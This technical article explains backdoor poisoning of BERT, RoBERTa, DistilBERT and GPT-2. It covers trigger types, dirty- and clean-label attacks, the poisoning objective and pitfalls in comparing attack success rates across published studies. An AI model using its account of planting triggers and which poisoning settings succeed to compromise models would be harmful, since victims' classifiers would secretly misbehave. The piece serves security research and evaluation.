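# Backdoor vulnerability of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2

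## The four models and what a backdoor in them is

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce an output the attacker has chosen whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the rule. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The classifier handles ordinary reviews well, but it labels any favourable review containing the string "tq" as negative.

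Attackers favour strings like "tq" as triggers because hardly anyone writes them. A common word would set off the backdoor by accident, and the model's owner might notice the odd answers. Triggers in published attacks have also included a fixed sentence, a grammatical structure, and a style of writing such as that of the Bible.

Four pre-trained models recur in this research: BERT, which Google published in 2018, and RoBERTa (Facebook AI), DistilBERT (Hugging Face) and GPT-2 (OpenAI), which followed in 2019. The developer of a pre-trained model has already trained it on a large body of general text. A user then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task, such as sorting reviews.

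All four models are old and tiny by the standards of 2026, and people still use them largely because they are small. Qualcomm's *Bert-Base-Uncased-Hf* is a version of BERT for phones and tablets whose listed uses include text classification and sentiment analysis. It starts from the same public checkpoint, or saved set of weights, that Lyu and colleagues attacked. NVIDIA's *GPT-2* documentation uses the model to test training software because it needs little computing power. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card showed 10,125,941 downloads in one month of mid-2026, although automated tests of that kind probably account for a good part of them. In recent research, *Annotate Rhetorical Relations with INCEpTION* (2025) describes a project that fine-tuned DistilBERT as a lighter and faster alternative to BERT.

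Security researchers also stay with these models because fine-tuning them takes little compute. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) say in *BERT* that their fine-tuning results can be reproduced in an hour or less on a single Google Cloud TPU. A laboratory can therefore train many poisoned copies and analyze them.

### Who can plant one

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to put a backdoor in a model. In data poisoning, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data, and training on them creates the backdoor. In weight poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters (its weights) before someone else uses or fine-tunes it. The two often go together, since an attacker can train a model on poisoned data and then publish the weights.

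What the attacker knows depends on their place in the supply chain. A contractor who trains a model for a client has the data, the model and the training procedure. According to Cheng and colleagues, someone who uploads a poisoned pre-trained model to a public platform may know the model's architecture and guess the task, but has neither the user's data nor control over the fine-tuning. This attacker has to use substitute data and hope that the backdoor survives. Others can only plant examples in public sources from which someone may later collect training text. Lyu and colleagues assume an attacker with access to all the data and the whole training process, so a weaker attacker might achieve lower success rates than they report.

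In its basic form, the attack is ordinary training with a second goal added. Cheng and colleagues write it as

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L(f(x;\theta),\,y) \;+ \sum_{(x^*,y_t)\in D_p} L(f(x^*;\theta),\,y_t)\Big]$$

where $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$, and the loss $L$ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the desired one. The first sum runs over the clean examples $D_c$ and keeps the model's normal behaviour intact. The second runs over the poisoned examples $D_p$, in which each input $x^*$ contains the trigger and each label is the attacker's target $y_t$.

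This formula doesn't specify which parameters carry the rule, so training determines them, and they may differ between models. Some weight-poisoning methods confine the change to one part of the network, in the extreme case to the 768 numbers that represent a single vocabulary entry.

### From a sentence to a label

All four models are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Following a poisoned sentence such as "a warm and tq funny film" through a transformer helps show what a backdoor has to do inside it.

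The tokenizer, a fixed procedure, first cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token its number in the model's vocabulary. Barolo (2026) notes in *From Tokens to Agents* that these numbers mean nothing by themselves. The model replaces each number with a token embedding, a vector that represents that vocabulary entry at the model's input. In the base versions of all four models the vector has 768 components. The model adds a second vector for the token's position, since word order would otherwise be lost, and BERT adds a third that marks which of two input sentences the token belongs to.

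At this stage "tq" has affected only its own place in the sentence. To change the verdict, its influence has to reach whichever vector the classifier uses, and attention is the part of the transformer that moves information from one token to another. Each layer computes from every token's vector a query, a key and a value, and then a table of weights:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

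The matrices $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns each row of the table into non-negative weights that sum to 1. The entry $A_{i,j}$ is the weight of token $j$ in row $i$, and the output for token $i$ is the average of all the values, weighted by that row. BERT runs twelve such computations, called attention heads, in parallel in every layer. If "tq" has a weight close to 1 in row $i$ of one head, that head's output for token $i$ comes almost entirely from the trigger.

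After attention comes the feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. In BERT it expands the 768 components to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. If attention has brought a trace of the trigger into a token's vector, the feed-forward block can turn it into a shift towards a negative prediction. Attention uses four matrices of 768 by 768 and the feed-forward block two of 768 by 3,072, so the feed-forward block holds about two-thirds of a layer's weights. Both parts add their results to the vector already there, and the next layer repeats the process.

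The last step is classification. BERT's tokenizer puts a special classification token in front of every input, and the final vector of that token, $C$, represents the whole text. Fine-tuning adds a matrix $W$ with one row per class, and $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^T)$ gives the class probabilities. In common implementations, BERT also passes $C$ through a small layer, the pooler, before classifying it. With two classes, $W$ holds 1,536 numbers, which are the only new parameters. Fine-tuning also adjusts all the other parameters, so a backdoor in a pre-trained model has to survive those changes.

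BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. The trigger "tq" can therefore alter every position from the first layer on, and the first token can draw on the trigger directly wherever it appears. GPT-2 is a decoder, in which each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Because the first token receives nothing from the rest of the sentence, a GPT-2 classifier uses the last token, as Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation specifies. The words before a trigger produce the same vectors as they would in a clean sentence, so only the trigger and the tokens after it can carry the backdoor's effect.

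When software processes texts in batches, it fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. Unless the user specifies which token is padding, the GPT-2 classifier uses the final position in each row, which may hold padding instead of text.

### The models side by side

Each of the four names covers more than one model or saved checkpoint. The table describes the small "base" versions, which backdoor research mostly uses. The name GPT-2 is especially easy to misread, because OpenAI used it in its paper for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while Lyu and colleagues attacked the smallest model in the family.

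| | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | GPT-2 (smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | encoder | encoder | encoder | decoder |
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Parameters | 110 million | about 125 million | 66 million | 124 million |
| Pre-training text | books and Wikipedia, 16 GB | BERT's text plus news, web pages and stories, 160 GB | same as BERT | web pages, 40 GB |
| Objective | fill in hidden words; judge whether two passages are consecutive | fill in hidden words | fill in hidden words; imitate BERT | predict the next token |
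| Tokenizer | WordPiece | byte-level BPE | WordPiece | byte-level BPE |
| Vocabulary | about 30,000 | about 50,000 | about 30,000 | 50,257 |
| Direction of attention | both ways | both ways | both ways | backwards only |
| Token used for classification | first | first | first | last |

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT mainly to predict tokens from the context on both sides. They picked 15% of the tokens in each passage for prediction, then replaced most of these with a mask token, swapped some for random tokens and left the others unchanged. BERT had to recover the originals. They also trained it to predict, using the classification token, whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text.

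RoBERTa keeps BERT's layers but changes the training and replaces the tokenizer. Liu, Ott and colleagues concluded in *RoBERTa* (2019) that Google had undertrained BERT. They used ten times as much text and larger batches, masked different tokens each time they repeated a passage, and dropped next-sentence prediction. These changes could explain why a backdoor behaves differently in BERT and RoBERTa, but the layout of the layers could not, because both models share it.

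DistilBERT is a half-depth model that Hugging Face distilled from BERT. Distillation trains a small "student" to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, give the example of a missing last word in "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful". BERT puts high probabilities on "day" and "life", and smaller ones on "future", "story", "world" and others. The student learns from this whole spread of probabilities, by minimising

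$$L_{ce} = -\sum_i t_i \log s_i$$

where $t_i$ is the teacher's probability for candidate $i$ and $s_i$ the student's. Sanh and colleagues combined this with BERT's own gap-filling loss and with a term that pulls the student's internal vectors into line with the teacher's. They removed the pooler and the vectors that distinguish a first sentence from a second. The student also had a head start, since its six layers began as copies of every second layer of BERT. Starting from random weights instead cost 3.69 points on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, while leaving out the gap-filling loss cost only 0.31. The finished model kept 97% of BERT's performance on those tests.

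DistilBERT is therefore closely related to BERT, so an attack that works equally well on both is weaker evidence of a general pattern than one that works equally well on BERT and GPT-2.

GPT-2 learned only to predict the next token. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) collected its training text from about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to, and removed every Wikipedia page. The smallest model has 124 million parameters. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* gives the number as 117 million, a mistake that still circulates. OpenAI acknowledged it in the notes to its code (copy on DagsHub).

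Devlin and colleagues built BERT base to match the size of GPT, GPT-2's predecessor, and called the two nearly identical in architecture apart from which tokens may attend to which. GPT-2 differs from BERT in the direction of attention too, but also in its training text, its objective, its tokenizer and the token used for classification, and OpenAI moved some of the normalisation steps inside the layers. A difference in vulnerability between BERT and GPT-2 could come from any of these.

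Each layer of this width holds about 7.1 million parameters, so twelve layers hold about 85 million and six about 42 million. The token embedding table has one row of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry, which comes to about 23 million parameters in BERT and DistilBERT and nearly 39 million in RoBERTa and GPT-2. The larger table accounts for the roughly 15 million parameters that RoBERTa has over BERT. DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers but is only 40% smaller because its embedding table is the same size. Adding the layers and embeddings together also supports the corrected count for GPT-2. Token embeddings make up about a fifth of BERT's parameters but more than a third of DistilBERT's, which affects comparisons of the share of a model's weights that an attack changes.

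### Two kinds of tokenizer

BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, which first splits the text at spaces and punctuation. The "uncased" versions common in backdoor research also convert the text to lower case. WordPiece then looks up each word in its vocabulary and breaks any word it does not find into smaller pieces that are in the vocabulary. If a word contains a symbol outside the vocabulary, the whole word becomes a general "unknown" token.

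GPT-2 and RoBERTa use byte-level byte-pair encoding, or BPE. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and it has 256 possible values. The vocabulary starts with these 256 and grows by repeatedly joining a frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new entry, until common words have their own entries. Since every text consists of bytes, there is never an unknown token. Radford and colleagues found that the plain procedure wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they forbade most joins between letters and punctuation but made an exception for spaces.

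The space before a word is normally part of its token, so because of that exception the same word can have two vocabulary entries with different embeddings. In Hugging Face's documentation, "Hello" is entry 15496 at the start of a text and entry 18435 after a space. A trigger word may likewise be one token at the start of a review and another in the middle, and a rare string may stay whole under one tokenizer but be split into pieces under the other. This matters to an attacker who wants to edit just one embedding.

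Liu and colleagues adopted the byte-level tokenizer because it can encode any text, although it did slightly worse on some tasks in their early experiments.

### Attack settings and measures

Data poisoning experiments differ mainly in how the attacker labels the poisoned examples and how many the attacker uses. Suppose a training set has 10,000 reviews and the attacker wants "tq" to make the model answer "negative", so "negative" is the target class.

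In a dirty-label attack, the attacker inserts "tq" into positive reviews and changes their labels to "negative". The model easily learns to associate the trigger with the label, because nothing else in these reviews explains it. The attack is also fairly easy for a person to spot, since the text of a glowing review contradicts its "negative" label.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker inserts "tq" only into reviews that are already negative, so every label stays correct and inspecting the labels reveals nothing. The attack is harder to carry out, mainly because it is difficult to fit a trigger into a text without distorting its meaning, according to Lyu and colleagues. There is probably also a simpler reason, at least for a word like "tq". If a review calls a film dull and badly acted, the model can predict "negative" from those words alone, so training does little to make it learn the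 trigger.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. At a rate of 1%, the attacker in this example alters 100 of the 10,000 reviews. Lyu and colleagues' main experiments use rates from 1% to 30%. Attacks at low rates are more realistic, because an attacker can seldom control much of a dataset and heavy dirty-label poisoning visibly shifts the class balance.

Two numbers then describe the result. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If "tq" goes into 500 positive test reviews and the model calls 450 of them negative, the ASR is 90%. Cheng and colleagues use the name label flip rate for the same quantity in classification. Reviews that were negative to begin with have to stay out of the count, since the model would call most of them negative with or without a backdoor.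 (Even then some positive reviews would have come out negative anyway, so a low ASR does not prove that a backdoor exists.)

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It measures how well the backdoor is hidden, but only when compared with the accuracy of an unpoisoned model with the same architecture and training. A score of 91% is a warning sign if the unpoisoned model scores 95%, but not if it also scores 91%.

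## Setting up a comparison that can show a difference

Ranking BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2 by their attack success rates (ASR) for the same backdoor often means very little. Some settings make the attack so easy that every model scores close to 1, and in others a high ASR comes from a model that no longer works at all. The tables of Lyu and colleagues contain examples of both.

### Label setting and the ceiling

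The evaluator first has to choose how to label the poisoned examples. With dirty labels and a poisoning rate of 1%, Lyu and colleagues' rare-word attack reaches an ASR of 0.999 on both BERT and RoBERTa and 0.993 on DistilBERT. They ran it on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The usual test set has 1,821 sentences, about half in each class, so the ASR is measured on roughly 910 sentences. The gap between 0.999 and 0.993 is five or six of them.

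This is a ceiling effect. The three models may well differ in how easily they learn the trigger, but the attack is too strong for the difference to show. Clean labels make the attack harder, and at the same rate it scores 0.218, 0.174 and 0.166. These scores are well below the maximum, but they are not far above what a model without a backdoor would get. A useful setting lies between these two, and the evaluator usually has to find it by trial.

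*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) also tests a "mix-label" setting, in which the attacker picks examples from all classes at random and gives them the target label. It found clean-label attacks weaker than the other two kinds. A BERT score from a mix-label experiment and a RoBERTa score from a clean-label one therefore aren't comparable, even if both papers used the same trigger and poisoning rate.

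### Poisoning rate and collapse

The same poisoning percentage can mean very different numbers of poisoned examples. In the versions of the datasets that Cui and colleagues use, 1% of SST-2 is 69 examples, while 1% of AG's News, a set of news items on four topics, is 1,080.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their percentage of the training data. They trained decoders with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, making up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most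 when they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

These decoders are roughly five to a hundred times the size of the smallest GPT-2, so the result may not fully carry over to small encoders. It is still a good reason to test several rates and plot the ASR against the number of poisoned examples. The evaluator can then compare how many examples each model needs before the ASR passes, say, 50%, since this number, unlike the ASR, has no upper limit.

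Very high rates cause a different problem. Lyu and colleagues also poisoned SST-2 at a rate of 90%. With dirty labels, a rare word, the Bible style and a sentence structure all reached an ASR of 1.000 on all four models, while clean accuracy lay between 0.499 and 0.501. With clean labels the results varied more (ASR first, then clean accuracy):

| Trigger | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
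| Rare word | 1.000 / 0.501 | 1.000 / 0.501 | 1.000 / 0.500 | 0.999 / 0.502 |
| Bible style | 0.841 / 0.694 | 0.998 / 0.501 | 0.861 / 0.716 | 0.998 / 0.501 |
| Sentence structure | 0.981 / 0.557 | 0.971 / 0.610 | 0.983 / 0.534 | 0.966 / 0.566 |

Someone who read only the ASRs would take most of these for nearly perfect attacks. But consider a model that answers "negative" to everything, where "negative" is the target class. It sends every triggered positive review to the target class, so its ASR is 1. On a balanced test set without triggers it gets all the negative reviews right and all the positive ones wrong:

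$$\text{clean accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 0.5$$

Most of the results at 90% look exactly like this. Such a model is useless, and its owner would notice at once.

In a balanced set, only half of the examples belong to each class, so a purely dirty-label or clean-label attack cannot alter 90% of the whole set. The 90% figure may mean that the attack altered every example available to it. With dirty labels, every positive review would then carry the trigger and the label "negative". Every label in the training set would be negative, and the model would learn to give only that answer. With clean labels, every negative review would carry the trigger and every review without it would be positive. The model could then collapse in another way, by ignoring the text and treating the trigger as the only sign of a negative review. It would call all ordinary reviews positive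 and again score 0.5, although it would still respond to the trigger. Clean accuracy for each class would distinguish these two outcomes, which have the same overall clean accuracy.

This may also be why the style attack with clean labels leaves BERT and DistilBERT with clean accuracies of about 0.7. If a model cannot recognise biblical prose reliably, it still has to use the content of the review. (Embedding poisoning, which changes only the trigger's own vector, keeps clean accuracy at about 0.91 even at this rate.)

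### Trigger and the floor

Even without a backdoor, a classifier will misclassify some inputs as the target class. Lyu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.908 for an unpoisoned model on SST-2. If its errors fall equally on both classes, it labels about 9% of positive reviews as negative. A trigger that has no effect will therefore appear to have an ASR of about 9%.

The errors need not fall equally. Let $e_n$ be the share of non-target inputs that the model gets wrong and $e_t$ the share of target-class inputs that it gets wrong. On a balanced test set with two classes,

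$$1 - \text{clean accuracy} = \frac{e_n + e_t}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_n \le 2\,(1 - \text{clean accuracy}).$$

For an accuracy of 0.908, the ASR floor can be anywhere from 0 to about 18%. This assumes the trigger leaves the rest of the sentence readable, which is roughly true of a rare word. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a BERT model trained on clean SST-2 data classified 8.92% of inputs with a rare-word trigger as the target class, almost exactly what the simple calculation predicts.

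Some triggers change a clean model's predictions more often than others. Cui and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 after removing every poisoned example, then tested it on triggered inputs. The attack success rate was 12% for a rare word, 15% for an inserted sentence, 32% for a sentence structure and 29% for a style. Software applies a structure or style by rewriting the whole sentence, which can damage its meaning. On their measure of similarity to the original, sentences with a rare word score 93, those with a new structure 66 and those in a new style 59. Shen and colleagues found that the meaning of some rewritten sentences had shifted to the target class, so the classifier labelled them correctly.

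The floor can account for most of a published result. Lyu and colleagues report an ASR of 0.361 for the sentence-structure trigger on BERT, with clean labels and a 1% poisoning rate, but Cui and colleagues' model reached 0.32 without any poisoned data.

The two sets of floors for style triggers differ widely. Shen and colleagues report that a clean BERT already sends 80% of Bible-style inputs from SST-2 to the target class, while Cui and colleagues report 29%. Differences in the rewritten sentences could explain the gap. With clean-label poisoning at a 1% rate, Lyu and colleagues' poisoned BERT reached only 38.4% in the same style, so a floor of 80% cannot apply to their test sentences. The evaluator should therefore measure the floor on the same inputs as the attack rather than take it from another paper.

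Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference:

$$\text{ASRD} = \left|\,\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\,\right|$$

Here $f_p$ is the poisoned model, $f_c$ is a model with the same architecture trained on clean data, and $T_p$ is the set of triggered test inputs. On SST-2 with BERT, this gives about 91 points for the rare-word trigger, 73 for the sentence-structure trigger and 15 for the Bible-style trigger.

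The difference is clearly a better measure than the raw ASR, but a high floor limits how large it can be. From a floor of 80%, an attack can gain at most 20 points. The style attack gains 15, about three-quarters of what was possible, so judging it by the difference alone underestimates it. Publishing both ASRs lets readers calculate either the difference or the share of the possible gain.

The trigger also has to be the same in practice, so the evaluator should give every model the same rewritten sentences and insert words at the same places. Position matters more for GPT-2, because each token can draw only on what comes before it. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), on how context changes a word's internal vector, warns that a lower score for a decoder does not show weaker sensitivity to context unless the researcher has controlled for the word's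 position. The same caution applies to a trigger that appears early in one test set and late in another.

### Task

The floor and the collapsed score both depend on the task. A model that always gives one answer has an accuracy of 0.25 on four balanced classes, as in AG's News, compared with 0.5 on two. On an unbalanced test set, its accuracy equals the target class's share of the examples. The floor is lower with four classes because a working model's mistakes are spread over three wrong classes, so fewer of them land in the target class.

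Text length also differs between datasets. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews, but SST-2 sentences average 19 words and IMDB reviews average 232, so a one-word trigger makes up a much smaller part of an IMDB input. Batch size can differ too. Lyu and colleagues trained in batches of 64 examples on SST-2 and 16 on AG's News. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them, possibly because the model then made fewer updates on poisoned data. A higher ASR on one task may therefore have little to do with the subject matter. It is safer to rank models within each task and then check whether the order holds in the others.

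### Training runs

Fine-tuning involves chance, since the order of the examples and the starting values of the new classification layer are random. Cui and colleagues average five runs in their tests of data poisoning. Lyu and colleagues train three models per setting and give only the averages in their main tables. Souly and colleagues run each pre-training setting three times and also show the lowest and highest results. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) still reports results from a single run.

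An average can hide a failed run, and this may have happened with GPT-2. With clean labels at 1%, Lyu and colleagues' rare-word attack scores 0.403 on GPT-2, nearly twice its score on BERT. But GPT-2's clean accuracy in that experiment is only 0.816, compared with 0.915 in a variant of the same attack. By the inequality above, an accuracy of 0.816 is compatible with up to 37% of non-target reviews being assigned to the target class without any trigger. Two normal runs at 0.915 and one failed run at 0.618 would average 0.816. This is only a guess at what happened, but the published average doesn't rule it out, so the higher attack score is poor evidence that GPT-2 is more vulnerable than BERT.

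Repeating fine-tuning does not remove the effect of chance in pre-training. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) examines copies of BERT that researchers pre-trained from different random starting points. They trained five models from each copy to work out whom a pronoun refers to, then measured gender bias. The copies' average scores varied by ±0.11, about twice the ±0.05 expected if the copies had been interchangeable, and one copy still stood out after 25 further runs. Gender bias is very different from backdoor vulnerability, but the public BERT checkpoint is likewise only one of many possible BERTs. A comparison of four public checkpoints therefore shows differences between those checkpoints, not necessarily between the four types of model.

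### What to report beside the ASR

A paper should report at least the attack success rate (ASR) of an unpoisoned model on the same triggered inputs and the clean accuracy of both models, preferably for each class. It should also state which inputs count towards the ASR. *BITE* (2022) follows the usual practice of excluding inputs that already belong to the target class. Including them would give an unpoisoned model with 91% accuracy an apparent ASR of about 50% on a balanced two-class test set.

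Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. If the trigger is "tq" but "tp" also sets off the backdoor, the model has learned a broader rule than the attacker intended. This metric could be especially useful for comparing models with different tokenizers, since two similar strings may share a token in one model but not in another.

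### Why a real gap is not yet an effect of architecture

Even if an evaluator avoids all these mistakes and finds that GPT-2 is easier to poison than BERT, the direction of attention may not be the cause. The two models also differ in tokenizer, training text, objective and classification token, and any of these could equally explain the result.

The other pairs are only somewhat better matched. BERT and RoBERTa have the same number of layers, which rules out depth as an explanation, but their tokenizers and pre-training differ. BERT and DistilBERT are the closest match because they share a tokenizer and training text, but they differ in depth, objective and pooler. Adding more attacks or tasks will not separate these factors, because they vary together in every comparison.

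*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier comparisons of encoders and decoders used models that also differed in size and training data. To separate these effects, it introduces Ettin, a family of paired encoders and decoders in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same layers and the same training data, up to 2 trillion tokens. The 150-million-parameter pair is closest in size to BERT and GPT-2, though it has 22 layers instead of 12.

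The models in each pair differ only in the direction of attention and the training objective, so comparing them measures the combined effect of both. An evaluator must also choose which token vectors each classifier uses. In a decoder, the first token's vector contains no information about the tokens after it, so averaging the vectors of all tokens in both models might be the fairest choice.

Training models the same way does not make them equally accurate. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scores 89.2, while a decoder with 400 million scores only 88.2. Their floors would differ too, so the evaluator would still have to measure each one.

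No published study appears to have tested backdoors on the Ettin models. The experiment would not take much compute, at least at the smaller sizes. The suite also includes more than 200 checkpoints saved during each model's training, which researchers could use to see whether susceptibility to a backdoor changes as pre-training continues. Weller and colleagues have already used the suite's paired encoders and decoders to compare gender bias, and found that the encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often. Until someone does the same for backdoors, claims that encoders or decoders are inherently easier to poison rest on comparisons between models that differ in too many ways.

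### Checklist for a published comparison table

- Find the label setting and convert the poisoning rate into a number of examples.
- If every ASR is above about 0.98, do not rank the models by it.
- Look for the ASR of an unpoisoned model on the same inputs. If the paper omits it, expect roughly 10% for a rare word in two-class sentiment data and 30% or more for a structure or style.
- Compare clean accuracy with that of an unpoisoned model of the same type. For two balanced classes, twice the error rate is the most that the floor can be, provided the trigger does not alter the rest of the text.
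- Check that the ASR leaves out inputs from the target class.
- Check how many runs lie behind each number, and distrust small gaps if the paper gives no spread.
- Before accepting an explanation based on architecture, list everything else that differs between the two models.

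## Poisoned training data and its success in each model

The simplest backdoor attacks change only the training data. The victim then trains the model in the usual way, so if the same poisoned examples work better on RoBERTa than on BERT, the cause must be a difference between the models, the training settings or chance. Lyu and colleagues ran five such attacks on three tasks, and in their results no model is consistently the easiest to poison.

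### Five kinds of trigger

BadNets, which began as an attack on image classifiers, inserts one rare string such as "cf" or "tq" at a random place in the text. AddSent inserts the same sentence in every text, here "I watched this 3D movie last weekend." TrojanLM inserts a new sentence that a language model writes to fit the context of each text. The sentence only has to contain certain words, here the names Alice and Bob.

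StyleBkd and SynBkd rewrite the whole text rather than inserting anything into it. StyleBkd uses a style-transfer model to turn the text into biblical prose. SynBkd uses a paraphrasing model to fit it to one grammatical pattern: a subordinate clause, a comma, then the subject and verb of the main clause. For example, "The film drags" might become "When you watch it, the film drags".

A model can learn the BadNets trigger from a single token. The AddSent trigger is a sentence of several tokens, but the model could learn to recognise it from "3D" alone. When the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, the model has to recognise a pattern that runs through the text. If better language models are easier to poison, the effect should appear with these last two triggers.

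### Results at a 1% poisoning rate

The main comparison uses clean labels. The tasks are sentiment (SST-2), toxic language in tweets (HSOL) and news topics (AG's News). The table gives the ASR after training without the extra attention loss that the paper proposes, averaged over three runs. Bold marks the highest score in each row.

| Task | Trigger | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
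| Sentiment | rare word | 0.218 | 0.174 | 0.166 | **0.403*** |
| | fixed sentence | 0.576 | 0.272 | **0.702** | 0.415 |
| | style | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.339 | **0.610*** |
| | syntax | 0.361 | 0.373 | **0.393** | 0.356 |
| | generated sentence | **0.606** | 0.487 | 0.565 | not run |
| Toxicity | rare word | 0.124 | **0.328** | 0.133 | 0.112* |
| | fixed sentence | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.101 | **0.696*** |
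| | style | 0.393 | 0.415 | 0.308 | **0.431*** |
| | syntax | 0.586 | 0.536 | **0.685** | 0.531 |
| | generated sentence | **0.405** | 0.381 | 0.384 | not run |
| Topic | rare word | 0.868 | **0.923** | 0.717 | 0.672 |
| | fixed sentence | 0.594 | 0.749 | **0.915** | 0.683 |
| | style | 0.141 | **0.584** | 0.169 | 0.263 |
| | syntax | 0.821 | **0.994** | 0.492 | 0.962 |
| | generated sentence | **0.777** | 0.668 | 0.717 | not run |

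\* GPT-2's clean accuracy is about four points or more below its best result on the same task.

Each model has the highest score in three or four of the fifteen rows and the lowest in another three or four. Changing only the task can reverse the order. For example, a syntax trigger scores 0.994 on RoBERTa and 0.492 on DistilBERT in topic classification, but 0.536 on RoBERTa and 0.685 on DistilBERT in toxicity detection.

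Small differences in the table mean little. The sentiment scores come from about 910 test sentences, so the choice of sentences alone gives an ASR of 0.2 a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and differences between training runs add more uncertainty. The syntax row for sentiment may barely measure the attack, because its scores are close to the floor that Cui and colleagues found for that kind of trigger.

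GPT-2 looks the most vulnerable only when the average includes settings where its clean accuracy dropped. Over all twelve rows in which it appears, its average score is 0.51, compared with 0.49 for RoBERTa and 0.43 for both BERT and DistilBERT, but its four highest scores all come from those settings. In the seven rows where its clean accuracy is normal, GPT-2 never has the highest score, and its average of 0.55 is below those of BERT (0.56), DistilBERT (0.58) and RoBERTa (0.63).

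GPT-2's rare-word score on sentiment, an ASR of 0.403, is the most doubtful because a single failed run could explain its clean accuracy of only 0.816 on that task. Such a run could classify up to 76% of non-target reviews as the target class without any trigger. The two normal runs would then need an average ASR of only 0.22 to produce the published score, close to BERT's 0.218.

GPT-2 probably learned the fixed-sentence trigger in toxicity detection, where the encoders failed to. Its success rate averaged 0.696 over three runs, while no encoder exceeded 0.12. Even if one GPT-2 run had assigned every triggered tweet to the target class, the other two would have had to average 0.54. GPT-2 isn't more vulnerable to fixed sentences in general, though, since the same trigger did worse on it than on BERT and DistilBERT in the sentiment task.

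With dirty labels, the published results at 1% cover only sentiment and the three encoders. The rare word and the fixed sentence both hit the ceiling, but the other triggers leave more room:

| Trigger (dirty labels, sentiment) | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.609 | 0.926 | 0.566 |
| Syntax | 0.608 | 0.613 | 0.563 |
| Generated sentence | 0.928 | 0.988 | 0.915 |

The gap between RoBERTa and BERT on the style trigger is by far the largest here. With clean labels, RoBERTa scores 0.366 and BERT 0.384 on the same trigger and task, so the gap nearly disappears.

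The choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of model. Lyu and colleagues also poisoned 1% of IMDB, whose film reviews are much longer than SST-2's sentences, and tested BERT. With clean labels, the style trigger's ASR rose from 0.384 on SST-2 to 0.842 on IMDB. That is a bigger change than any gap between models in the three style rows of the main table. The rare word only went from 0.218 to 0.279. A long review in biblical prose contains far more evidence of the style than a single sentence does, whereas one "tq" is still one "tq". (IMDB is also a larger dataset, so 1% of it is more examples.)

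In Lyu and colleagues' tests on SST-2, more training did not make up for a weak trigger. They trained BERT with clean labels for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and none of the rare-word, fixed-sentence, style and syntax attacks reached an ASR of 0.90 while keeping clean accuracy near normal. With dirty labels, the fixed-sentence attack did so in three epochs and the rare-word attack in four.

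### Capacity, depth and pre-training

A common idea is that larger and more capable models are easier to poison, perhaps because they have the capacity to learn an extra rule. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from attacks on sentiment classifiers. It found that BERT and RoBERTa were the most vulnerable, followed by LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Models built on Doc2Vec, an older method that turns a whole document into one vector, were the most resistant.

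The evidence that capacity matters is weaker than that ranking suggests. At poisoning rates of 3% and above, the attack always succeeded on the LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, so those results don't show which of the three is most vulnerable. Doc2Vec was more resistant at low rates, but this may have little to do with its size. It compresses a whole document into one vector before classification, and a short trigger may get lost in the process.

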